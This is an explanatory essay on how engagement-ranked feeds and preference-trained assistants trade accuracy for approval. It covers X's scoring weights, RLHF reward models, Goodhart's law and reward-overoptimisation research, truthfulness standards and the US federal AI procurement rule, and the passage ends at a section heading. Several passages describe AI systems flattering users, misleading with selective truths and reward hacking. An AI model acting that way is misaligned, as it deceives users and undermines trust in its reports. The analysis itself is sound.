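# Designing AI systems to seek truth rather than engagement, and what recommender objectives do to accuracy

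## How feeds and chatbots are optimised

A social media feed is a list of posts that software selects and orders for each user from far more than anyone could read. An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a language model that writes replies to what a user types. Many people now get their news from feeds and put factual questions to assistants, so the accuracy of both matters, but engineers rarely tune for it. They tune feeds mostly for engagement, meaning visible actions such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing, staying and coming back. They tune assistants largely for approval, meaning which of several answers people prefer.

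A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build or train it to maximise. When they cannot measure what they care about, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Truth is hard to measure quickly enough to be useful. A post can collect likes within seconds, before anyone has checked its claim. Li and Gao (2026) met this problem in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a study of posts on X (formerly Twitter) about the 2024 American election. They resorted to rating the websites that posts linked to, which let them label only 2.2% of some 40 million posts.

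### How a feed scores a post

Most large recommender systems, the software behind feeds, predict how likely a user is to engage with an item in a particular setting, such as a time of day or a type of device. Engineers fit the predictive model to logs of past behaviour. The feed then shows the items with the highest estimates, in descending order. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that the logs mostly hold implicit signals, such as how long someone lingered, and few explicit ratings.

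Outsiders know X's machinery unusually well, because the company published much of its code in March 2023 and released it again in January 2026. In the 2023 version, each time a user opened the "For You" feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model thinned the pool. A neural network then estimated, for every post left, the probability that this user would like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. A last step combined the estimates into one number:

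score = Σ w(action) × P(action)

P(action) is the forecast probability of an action, and w(action) is its weight, the number of points the company assigns it. Li and Gao stress that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights express the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 a reply earned 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

In a hypothetical example, a platform is choosing whether to put an accurate post or a false one at the top of someone's feed. It scores each post by adding 1 point for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a share.

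| Action | Weight | Accurate post | False post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 |
| Score | | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The false post ranks first, although this user is less likely to like it. Nobody at the company chose to favour false posts, and no term in the sum depends on whether a post is false. Most of the lead comes from replies, which earn 10 points each whether they are angry corrections or grateful answers. Without the reply points, the false post would still lead, but by less, scoring 0.14 to the accurate post's 0.10.

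In practice, false posts may more often outscore accurate ones by attracting one-click reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, Li and Gao found that replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for credible ones. The low-credibility posts got more of their engagement from one-click reactions. An additive score also allows this, because points from any action can replace points from any other. A false post with no chance of a reply or a share, but a 0.25 chance of a like, would still outscore the accurate post above. Under X's 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the chance of a like offset a fall of one point in the chance of a reply.

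Weights can also be negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of the 2023 code, highlighted the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested". If the invented platform took off 50 points for that tap, and only the false post had a chance of receiving one, at 0.01, its score would drop from 0.54 to 0.04 and the accurate post would lead. But people also tap "not interested" on true things they would rather not hear, so the penalty lowers the scores of posts that annoy people, whether true or false, and misses false posts that don't.

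Platforms often revise the points they assign to user actions. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the values X published in August 2026: about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 by early December. X had also built labels that would cancel the reply points of posts that fish for replies, though Mick could not confirm that they were in force. The 2026 release kept the additive formula of the 2023 code.

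YouTube and Facebook have each seen a fault in one measure of engagement and replaced it with another. In 2012 YouTube switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for watch time, because clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to comments and exchanges between friends.

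Whatever the weights, a feed uses the reactions it collects to make its next forecasts. Users can react only to what the feed has shown them, and they react most to items at the top, so small early leads tend to grow. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to songs by unknown artists, ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, popularity varied widely between identical runs, and a song's quality, as measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its success. Popularity diverged from quality without any personalisation or manipulation, though the experiment concerned taste in music rather than truth.

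### How human preferences train an assistant

After its initial training on web text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Companies turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then have it write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well under a statistical model of those choices. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this method in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons.

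The people who choose between answers may be ordinary users or paid raters with written instructions. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side, and other chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Some companies train on these reactions, and others use them only to compare models.

The statistical summary is a reward model, usually a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score, r. Engineers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a rule from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

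P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that a rater chooses an answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Engineers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the total penalty across all comparisons as low as they can, where the penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen answer). If the model gave an answer a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose that answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other.

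Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about a popular misconception, one accurate but full of qualifications and the other confident but false, and 70% of them prefer the false one. The scores that best fit these choices put the false answer ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. As with the feed, the formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the scores only as far as raters notice it and care about it. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often not the correct one, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

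The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters towards the answers that scored well. Engineers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the assistant does not lose its general abilities in pursuit of a high score:

objective = average r − β × (distance from the starting model)

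The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The assistant that maximises this objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gave the two answers above equally often, the trained assistant would give the false one 70% of the time with β at 1, the same share as among the raters. Weakening the penalty amplifies that majority, to 84% with β at 0.5 and 99.98% with β at 0.1.

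Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer, for instance to a mathematical problem, and rewards the model if it is right. Truth is therefore already part of the objective where a program can check it. Programs can seldom check answers about history, health or politics, so in 2026 the training signal for those still comes largely from the preferences of people or of other AI models that stand in for them.

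### One kind of proxy, two kinds of output

Feeds and chatbots both rely on a model that predicts human reactions from past ones, and engineers maximise that model's output. Lerman calls the problem "functional misalignment", meaning that the system predicts behaviour as designed, but behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. Lerman argues that quick, emotional responses crowd out considered ones in the data because they are more frequent and easier to predict. The argument is theoretical, and it fits feeds better than chatbots, because the raters who judge a chatbot's answers stop to compare them. It fits chatbots more closely when a company trains them on users' passing reactions, or on engagement itself, as Meta has done with some chatbots.

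Feeds and chatbots differ mainly in who makes the claims. A feed selects from what other people wrote. It can spread a false claim or bury it, and creators can learn from it over time which subjects do well, but it cannot show a falsehood that nobody has posted. A chatbot composes its own text, so preference training changes what it asserts, and it can produce a new error on a question no one has written about. Other users can see and dispute a false post, whereas a chatbot's false answer usually reaches one reader in private. A feed's designer can respond to false claims by reordering, labelling or removing posts, but a chatbot's designer has to change what the model writes.

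### Goodhart's law

A number that tracks quality well tends to stop doing so once people try to raise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it is the main reason to worry about proxies that look reasonable at first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this usually happens. Early in training, a high proxy score goes together with real quality. Later, training reaches unfamiliar kinds of answer for which a high score no longer indicates real quality, and superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

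A proxy score is the true value plus an error, so picking the best-scoring of ten answers favours both good answers and answers with lucky errors. Picking the best of ten thousand favours both more strongly. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, half of every gain in score is real, however many answers are compared. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the top scores come mostly from lucky errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the true goal.

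Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2023 by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges and training against imperfect copies of it. The score given by the fixed model rose at first, roughly with the square root of the trained model's distance from its starting point, and then stalled or fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same set-up, with up to 300,000 comparisons, to study how far developers can safely optimise. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance. Beyond a distance of about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. Because this limit grows with the logarithm of M, a company must square its number of comparisons to double the safe distance, say from ten thousand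 to a hundred million, and the gain then rises by only about 41%.

The judge in these experiments is also a model of preference, so they measure only the gap between a proxy for approval and approval itself. There is a second gap, between approval and truth, and more comparisons of the same kind do not close it. In the invented cases above, the false post and the false answer would still be ranked higher even if the feed predicted every like and reply perfectly and the reward model matched the raters exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test a finished system on fresh human judgements, hostile prompts and calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Calibration tests can expose the second gap because they need known answers, but fresh judgements cannot if they come from people who share the raters' misconception.

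### Accurate content and accurate beliefs

Anyone who wants to replace the proxy with accuracy has to specify whether they mean the accuracy of the system's content or of its users' beliefs. Content accuracy is how closely the claims a system shows or makes match the facts. For an assistant, this is close to truthfulness, the tendency to avoid stating falsehoods, which differs from honesty, the tendency to state only what it believes. Belief accuracy is how closely users' beliefs match the facts after they have used the system.

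The accuracy of content and the accuracy of people's beliefs can change separately. In a city where burglars break into one home in 200 each year, a feed could show a resident a true report of a burglary every morning. Every post would be correct, but the resident might well come to think the risk is one in 20. A false post that nearly every reader recognises as false lowers content accuracy but barely changes beliefs. A correct answer from an assistant does not make a user's beliefs more accurate if the user does not believe it.

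Fact-checkers can assess the accuracy of posts or answers from a sample, without involving users. To learn how a system affects users' beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think, compare the replies with the facts, and do the same for a similar group who used another version of the system or none at all.

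## Deciding what counts as accurate

Nobody has a list of all true statements, so designers have to measure the accuracy of posts, answers or beliefs against a proxy: a fact-checker's ruling, a publisher's reputation, agreement between political opponents, or the way events turn out. Each proxy gives the wrong result for some claims and no result for others. A system trained to satisfy fact-checkers will also reproduce their mistakes.

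### Checking claims and rating publishers

A fact-checker takes a single claim, such as "the city's murder rate doubled last year", looks for evidence and publishes a ruling with reasons. This works well for specific claims about things that someone has recorded, and readers who doubt a ruling can follow the reasoning. It cannot settle a value judgement or a prediction. It is also slow, so most posts and nearly all chatbot answers go unchecked. The choice of what to check can introduce a bias even if every ruling is correct. If fact-checkers spend most of their time on one party's politicians, a system trained on the rulings will get more examples of falsehoods from that party and may learn to treat that party's vocabulary as a sign that a claim is false.

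A claim's accuracy can also depend on how people read its wording. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest by volume. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems assert, suggests scoring each reading separately and weighting it by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way. If 80% of listeners take "biggest" to mean tallest, the claim scores 0.8 out of 1.

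A source quality rating is an expert's score for a publisher's reliability, applied to every article from that publisher. One rating covers thousands of articles, including one published a minute ago. But it does not distinguish a publisher's true articles from its false ones, so a feed that ranks by source will put a reliable newspaper's rare false story above an accurate one from a disreputable site. Source ratings also can't be applied to posts without links, which is partly why Li and Gao could label so few of their posts, and they don't detect posts that misdescribe the sound articles they link to. An assistant writes its own text, so a rating can only help choose what the assistant reads or cites.

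### Agreement among people who usually disagree

A designer can instead ask users to judge a claim and count it as accurate only if people on opposing sides approve it. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, works roughly this way. The method relies on opponents having different biases. Suppose three-quarters of a platform's users support one party, and 80% of them would approve a false claim that flatters it, compared with 10% of everyone else. The claim would get 62.5% approval in a simple vote, but it would be rejected if it needed a majority on each side.

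The rule still approves misconceptions that both sides share and rejects true claims that one side refuses to accept. In the 1920s most geologists dismissed the idea that continents move, and a panel drawn from rival schools would probably have rejected it. The Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do*, an essay on John Stuart Mill and AI, adds that notes can arrive late or never, and that a search for common ground may marginalise unusual positions. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true.

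### Questions that events settle

Some questions answer themselves in time, such as who wins an election or whether it rains tomorrow. A designer can ask for a probability in advance and score it afterwards. The usual method is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 0.7 pays 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 1.0 pays nothing if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.30. In general, if the real probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average cost is

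(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Stating one's real probability is therefore the best policy. This depends on squaring the error. With a plain penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome, exaggeration pays:

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
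| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score also rewards knowledge beyond calibration. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one, and averages 0.21. Someone who can identify the third of days when rain has a 90% chance, forecasts 0.9 for those, and correctly rules out rain on the rest averages 0.03. Scores also depend on how predictable the events are, and anyone can score well by forecasting sunrises, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

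Events are hard to dispute, but they settle only some questions, and often too late to rank this morning's posts. They never settle whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment, because nobody observes the same economy without the rise. A designer doesn't have to wait for future events, though, because the formula works equally well on an assistant's stated confidence about any question with a known answer.

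Because the better standards are slow and expensive, it makes sense to use them to audit the cheaper ones. Evans and colleagues propose using inexpensive software to screen any mildly suspicious AI statement and investigating a few cases exhaustively. Developers would tune the software to predict what an investigation would conclude.

### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

For assistants, a designer must also choose between truthfulness, which judges statements against the world, and honesty, which judges them against what the system believes. An assistant that gives outdated opening hours because its directory is outdated is honest but not truthful. If it gives the correct hours while its internal workings indicate different ones, it is truthful on that occasion but not honest. A system that never states anything meets both standards, so the designer must also reward usefulness.

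Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for outsiders to enforce, because an outsider can check a statement without looking inside the system. Testing honesty requires a way to read a machine's beliefs, and a developer could escape the test by building a system that nobody can interpret. If training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A product that combines many models could also mislead users even if the model that answers them is honest, much as a company can mislead customers through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false.

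No system can avoid every falsehood, so the paper sets the lower standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such at the time. Evaluators first estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using everything known when they evaluate it, including evidence that emerged after it was made. They then ask what a competent system would have said. For example, a sales assistant's claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light would be negligent if the hat blocks only one type and most comparable systems would have described it correctly or admitted ignorance.

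Evans and colleagues also describe a numerical version, in which evaluators and a panel of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators, with hindsight, give a claim 0.05. The claim is negligent if the panel gives it 0.1, but excusable if the panel gives it 0.6. The standard rises as the panel improves, but it doesn't depend on the ability of the system being judged, since otherwise a company could excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak model.

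Evaluators can weight each statement by (1 − accuracy)^a to stop many small inaccuracies from outweighing a flagrant lie. Four statements with an accuracy of 0.75 together weigh as much as one complete falsehood when a is 1, but only a quarter as much when a is 2.

The comparison fails where every system has the same incentive or blind spot, because a falsehood they all share looks excusable. The comparison also requires evaluators who understand the subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. Where that is no longer true, evaluators need help from other AI systems or programs that can check the answer.

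### True statements that mislead

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a cold remedy. The assistant replies that 95% of people who took it in a trial recovered within ten days, that none had a serious side effect, and that doctors in 30 countries prescribe it. All of this is true, but 95% of the people who took nothing also recovered within ten days. A fact-checker checking each claim would pass the whole reply, yet the user would wrongly believe that the remedy works.

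Evans and colleagues exclude such cases from their basic standard because "misleading" is too vague to enforce and depends on the listener. They rely instead on follow-up questions, a technique they call truthfulness amplification. The user could ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" or "Would an independent auditor call your answer misleading?" The assistant must then correct the impression, state a plain falsehood that the standard forbids, or refuse to answer, which ought to make the user suspicious.

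This puts the burden on users, who have to suspect something before they ask. The people most likely to be misled are the least likely to ask, and a system that can predict who will ask could mislead only the others. A ban on false statements may also push a system towards other ways of misleading people. If training rewards a sales assistant for closing sales but rules out lies, it will favour selective truths, flattery and well-chosen anecdotes, which are harder to spot. Evaluators can limit the damage by asking the follow-up questions themselves, on a large scale, before release, but they would need to measure what users come to believe to know whether this had worked.

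### Who decides

Critics of official truth standards fear something like the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which rewrites the record to suit the government. Whoever controls the standard controls what millions of people hear from their assistants, so every government and lobby has a reason to capture it. A government could do this subtly by appointing sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents. Developers would then train the next generation of AI judges on those precedents. An error could remain after the people who made it had left, and few users would see the evidence against it because every certified assistant would repeat the error. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously and add that rules for machines could spread to people, for example if employers or courts began to expect statements that an AI system had vetted.

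Evans and colleagues' main safeguard is to let an assistant express almost any view with suitable caveats. It could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evaluators would penalise an unqualified claim that the minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would allow a tentative one that mentioned the disagreement. They would also base rulings on evidence, not precedent, and revise them when the evidence changed. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder for one interest to capture them all, but more likely that some interest would capture at least one. Evans and colleagues therefore also consider decentralised models such as Wikipedia and prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities.

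Caveats are an imperfect protection. If every answer carries them, users will skip them as they skip terms of service. People also disagree about which questions are open, so a biased evaluator could treat a disputed question as settled and then penalise one side for overconfidence.

Most of the work of making an AI system accurate has little to do with political disputes. People ask assistants how a drug interacts with alcohol, when a treaty came into force or why their code fails, and everyone who checks such questions carefully reaches the same answer. An AI system can help search for a cancer treatment without anyone deciding which religion is true. Even on the minimum wage, an assistant can accurately report what surveys of economists found and what each side argues. A standard limited to questions on which careful inquirers agree would still prevent many errors and would be of little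 use to a censor. It would do less for democratic debate, which is often about contested questions.

Certification could also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose an uncertified assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, but its users check nine answers in ten and catch every error in those they check. They then believe false answers 0.5% of the time. A certified assistant gets only 1% wrong, but its users check nothing, so they believe twice as many false answers. Evans and colleagues reply that a system with fewer errors could still do less harm overall, and that people should go on verifying answers when the stakes are high. Whether people would keep doing so is an empirical question, and certification gives them a reason to check less.

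Mill's objection would apply even to an incorruptible evaluator. In *On Liberty* he argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a false one is useful because answering it teaches people why they hold the opposite view. In 1867 Mill asked Parliament to replace "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights, and lost. An assistant held to the informed consensus of the day might well have told its users that women were naturally unsuited to politics. The Cosmos Institute concludes that truth-seeking is something people do by testing their convictions against one another, and that a machine that gives them verdicts weakens the habit even when it is correct. On this view, a good system would present the strongest counterarguments and let users judge for themselves.

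The essay also acknowledges limits to Mill's argument. Where feeds optimise for engagement, false claims can circulate openly without being effectively rebutted, so open debate does not work there as Mill expected. Debate also needs some agreed facts, since two people cannot usefully argue about the minimum wage from invented employment figures. Mill's argument is a good reason for an assistant to present an unresolved dispute as unresolved, but it does little to excuse a made-up citation or a wrong dose.

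### The American procurement rule

The United States has written a truth standard for AI, though only for systems that the federal government buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

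Few people would object to the truth-seeking clause on its own, and its requirement to acknowledge uncertainty resembles what Evans and colleagues proposed. But the order gives no procedure for deciding what is true, and it takes sides on some questions. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a threat to reliable AI, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", both of which social scientists study with data, among the concepts that DEI brings into models. A model that accurately summarised research on discrimination in hiring could satisfy the first principle and still draw a complaint under the second. The order also cites a real failure of accuracy, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

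In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, user guides, and a channel for reporting outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for test scores on accuracy, honesty and bias. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on in its own letter.

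The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June 2026 draft barred contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that officials could test a model without warning against undisclosed benchmarks. A vendor would then have had to meet a standard of truth it could not see. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

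GSA softened the text in the version that took effect on October 19, 2026, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This version drops the ban on embedded judgements and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Contractors must report any material change that makes outputs substantially less truthful within seven days. The government may still test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" of its choosing, and may suspend a model at any time.

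Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that critics welcomed the change but were not fully reassured. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the retreat reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use it to exclude vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause reduced the room for political pressure but did not eliminate it.

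The episode partly supports the ministry-of-truth objection. A government put its own political quarrel in the same two-paragraph definition as a truth standard, and the revision kept the vaguest terms. But public comment led to the removal of some of the worst wording within months, and the rule still lets companies sell other models to everyone else.

The requirement is still in force. On October 20 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). GSA's clause is an interim policy, and as of October the agency had not scheduled the formal rulemaking that would make it permanent. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

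## What engagement ranking does to the accuracy of a feed

After choosing a standard of accuracy, a designer needs to find out how the current objective affects accuracy by that standard. Most researchers who have studied this in feeds used ratings of source quality, so they measured people's exposure to unreliable publishers, not to false claims.

Unreliable material could do well in a feed because people prefer to engage with it, in which case it would get extra likes and shares however the feed was ordered. The ranking could also add to the problem by showing people more of it than they would otherwise see. Researchers usually separate these causes by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, regardless of reactions.

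### What people choose to engage with

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) ran the largest study of people's own choices, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, most of them posted in January 2024. They rated each post by the quality of the linked site's publisher, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined six sets of expert scores, and counted the post's likes and reshares.

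Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts only with that same user's other posts, because people who link to unreliable sites may have more followers or write catchier posts than other people, which could skew a simple comparison of averages. If someone links to Reuters on Monday and to the conspiracy site Infowars on Tuesday, the author and the audience are roughly the same, so a difference in engagement is more likely to come from the link. On average, posts that linked to the lowest-rated sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's posts that linked to the highest-rated sites.

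Lower-rated links did better on all seven platforms, including those with mostly left-leaning users. The political slant that did better varied by platform, with conservative news ahead on conservative platforms and liberal news ahead on liberal ones.

Mastodon matters most here because it shows posts in chronological order, so engagement ranking cannot explain the particularly large gap there. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users may prefer the lower-rated material for qualities such as novelty, negativity or moral tone, though they did not test this. The gap also came more from weak engagement with a few famous and reliable outlets, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually strong engagement with unreliable ones. Paywalls did not explain it.

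A 7% lead is enough to put one post above an otherwise identical one. But posts in a real feed differ by far more than that in author and topic, so source quality would probably seldom decide their order. X was the only platform that published view counts, and lower-rated links did get more views there. However, the correlation between quality and views was only about a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement, so X's ranking did not turn the full engagement advantage into views. X may have been limiting the spread of posts with lower-rated links, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

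Reliable news also drew more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it. For example, if a platform carries five reliable links for every unreliable one, and each reliable link gets 100 reactions while each unreliable link gets 107, reliable links get 500 reactions for every 107 on unreliable ones. This helps reconcile earlier studies that found falsehood outperforms truth with others that found most of the news people share is reliable.

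The study covers little more than one month and leaves out Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It also provides little evidence about users who link only to good sources or only to bad ones, because their posts allow no comparison between the two.

### How ranking could push errors upwards

A small difference in engagement could grow if a feed is repeatedly ranked by it. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this feedback mathematically. The question might be how much good a vaccine does, with a single number as the true answer. Users' initial opinions follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so most people are roughly right and a few are far off in either direction. News articles vary in the same way. Users can see from the headline which side an article takes, and most prefer their own side, but they have to click to learn its exact position. They also click more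 on articles near the top.

After reading an article, a user may "highlight" it, which in the model means liking or sharing it. Users do this only if the article's position is close to their own, and those with extreme opinions do it more readily. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a user is the kind of person who highlights anything is

P = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance between the user's opinion and the centre, in standard deviations. (About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the centre of a bell curve.) Combining this formula with the bell curve shows where the highlights come from:

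| Distance from the truth | Users at that distance, per 1,000 at the truth | Chance of being a highlighter | Highlighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 607 | 39% | 239 |
| 2 | 135 | 86% | 117 |
| 3 | 11 | 99% | 11 |

People who are exactly right are the largest group but never highlight anything, and the most extreme people are eager to highlight but rare. The number of people who highlight therefore peaks about 1.2 standard deviations from the truth, on both sides.

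The platform gives an article 1 point for each click and η further points for each highlight, and ranks articles by their totals. In the long run, the clicks that go to articles with a given position are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × highlights per click) × (number of articles with that position)

If η is zero, clicks follow the supply of articles and cluster around the truth. Suppose that articles near the truth get 5 highlights per 100 clicks and articles further out get 20. With η at 10, the first factor is 1.5 for the accurate articles and 3 for the others, so the less accurate ones get twice as many clicks per article published. Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation. Misinformation, which they measure as the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement also rose, so the platform had no reason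 to stop raising η. They call this "crowding out the truth", and it happens even though nobody in the model wants to mislead anyone.

The result depends on who highlights articles. If everyone is equally likely to, a higher η makes the feed more accurate, because most people are close to the truth and their highlights raise articles that are also close to it. Germano and colleagues think this describes subjects such as restaurant reviews. For politics, they cite earlier research on Facebook, which found that people at the ideological extremes did much of the sharing of political news but not of sport or entertainment.

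The model also assumes that users' opinions centre on the truth, so it treats extreme opinions as wrong. When most people share a misconception, those far from the average may be right, as the early supporters of continental drift were. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each like and share, which would give platforms a reason to lower η without anyone having to judge what is true. The model implies that this tax would make the feed less accurate on any subject where moderate people share as readily as extreme ones.

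Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, which in effect raised η, allowed a test of the model against real events. In Italy, the test used 26,558 survey responses from the year around the change. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, people who formed their political opinions with the help of the internet became 4.6 percentage points more likely to do so, relative to those who formed theirs without it. In the United States, the proportion of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points relative to users of other social media, from a base of 19%.

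The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook itself. Italy's general election in March 2018 could also have affected the result, but the result remained when Germano and colleagues left out the months before the vote. The American surveys were few and irregular. Neither country's surveys measured whether people had seen anything false, so the evidence supports the model's prediction about extremism but does not test its prediction about misinformation.

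An experiment on Facebook tested the effect of resharing more directly. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with the company removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 users for three months, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of the average Facebook feed to begin with. Removing reshares cut content from those sources by 30.6%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* by CSMaP, a New York University research centre that took part. Resharing therefore brings unreliable material into feeds, but it also brings in a lot of reliable news, since removing reshares cut the proportion of political news by more than half.

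### Three feeds on Bluesky

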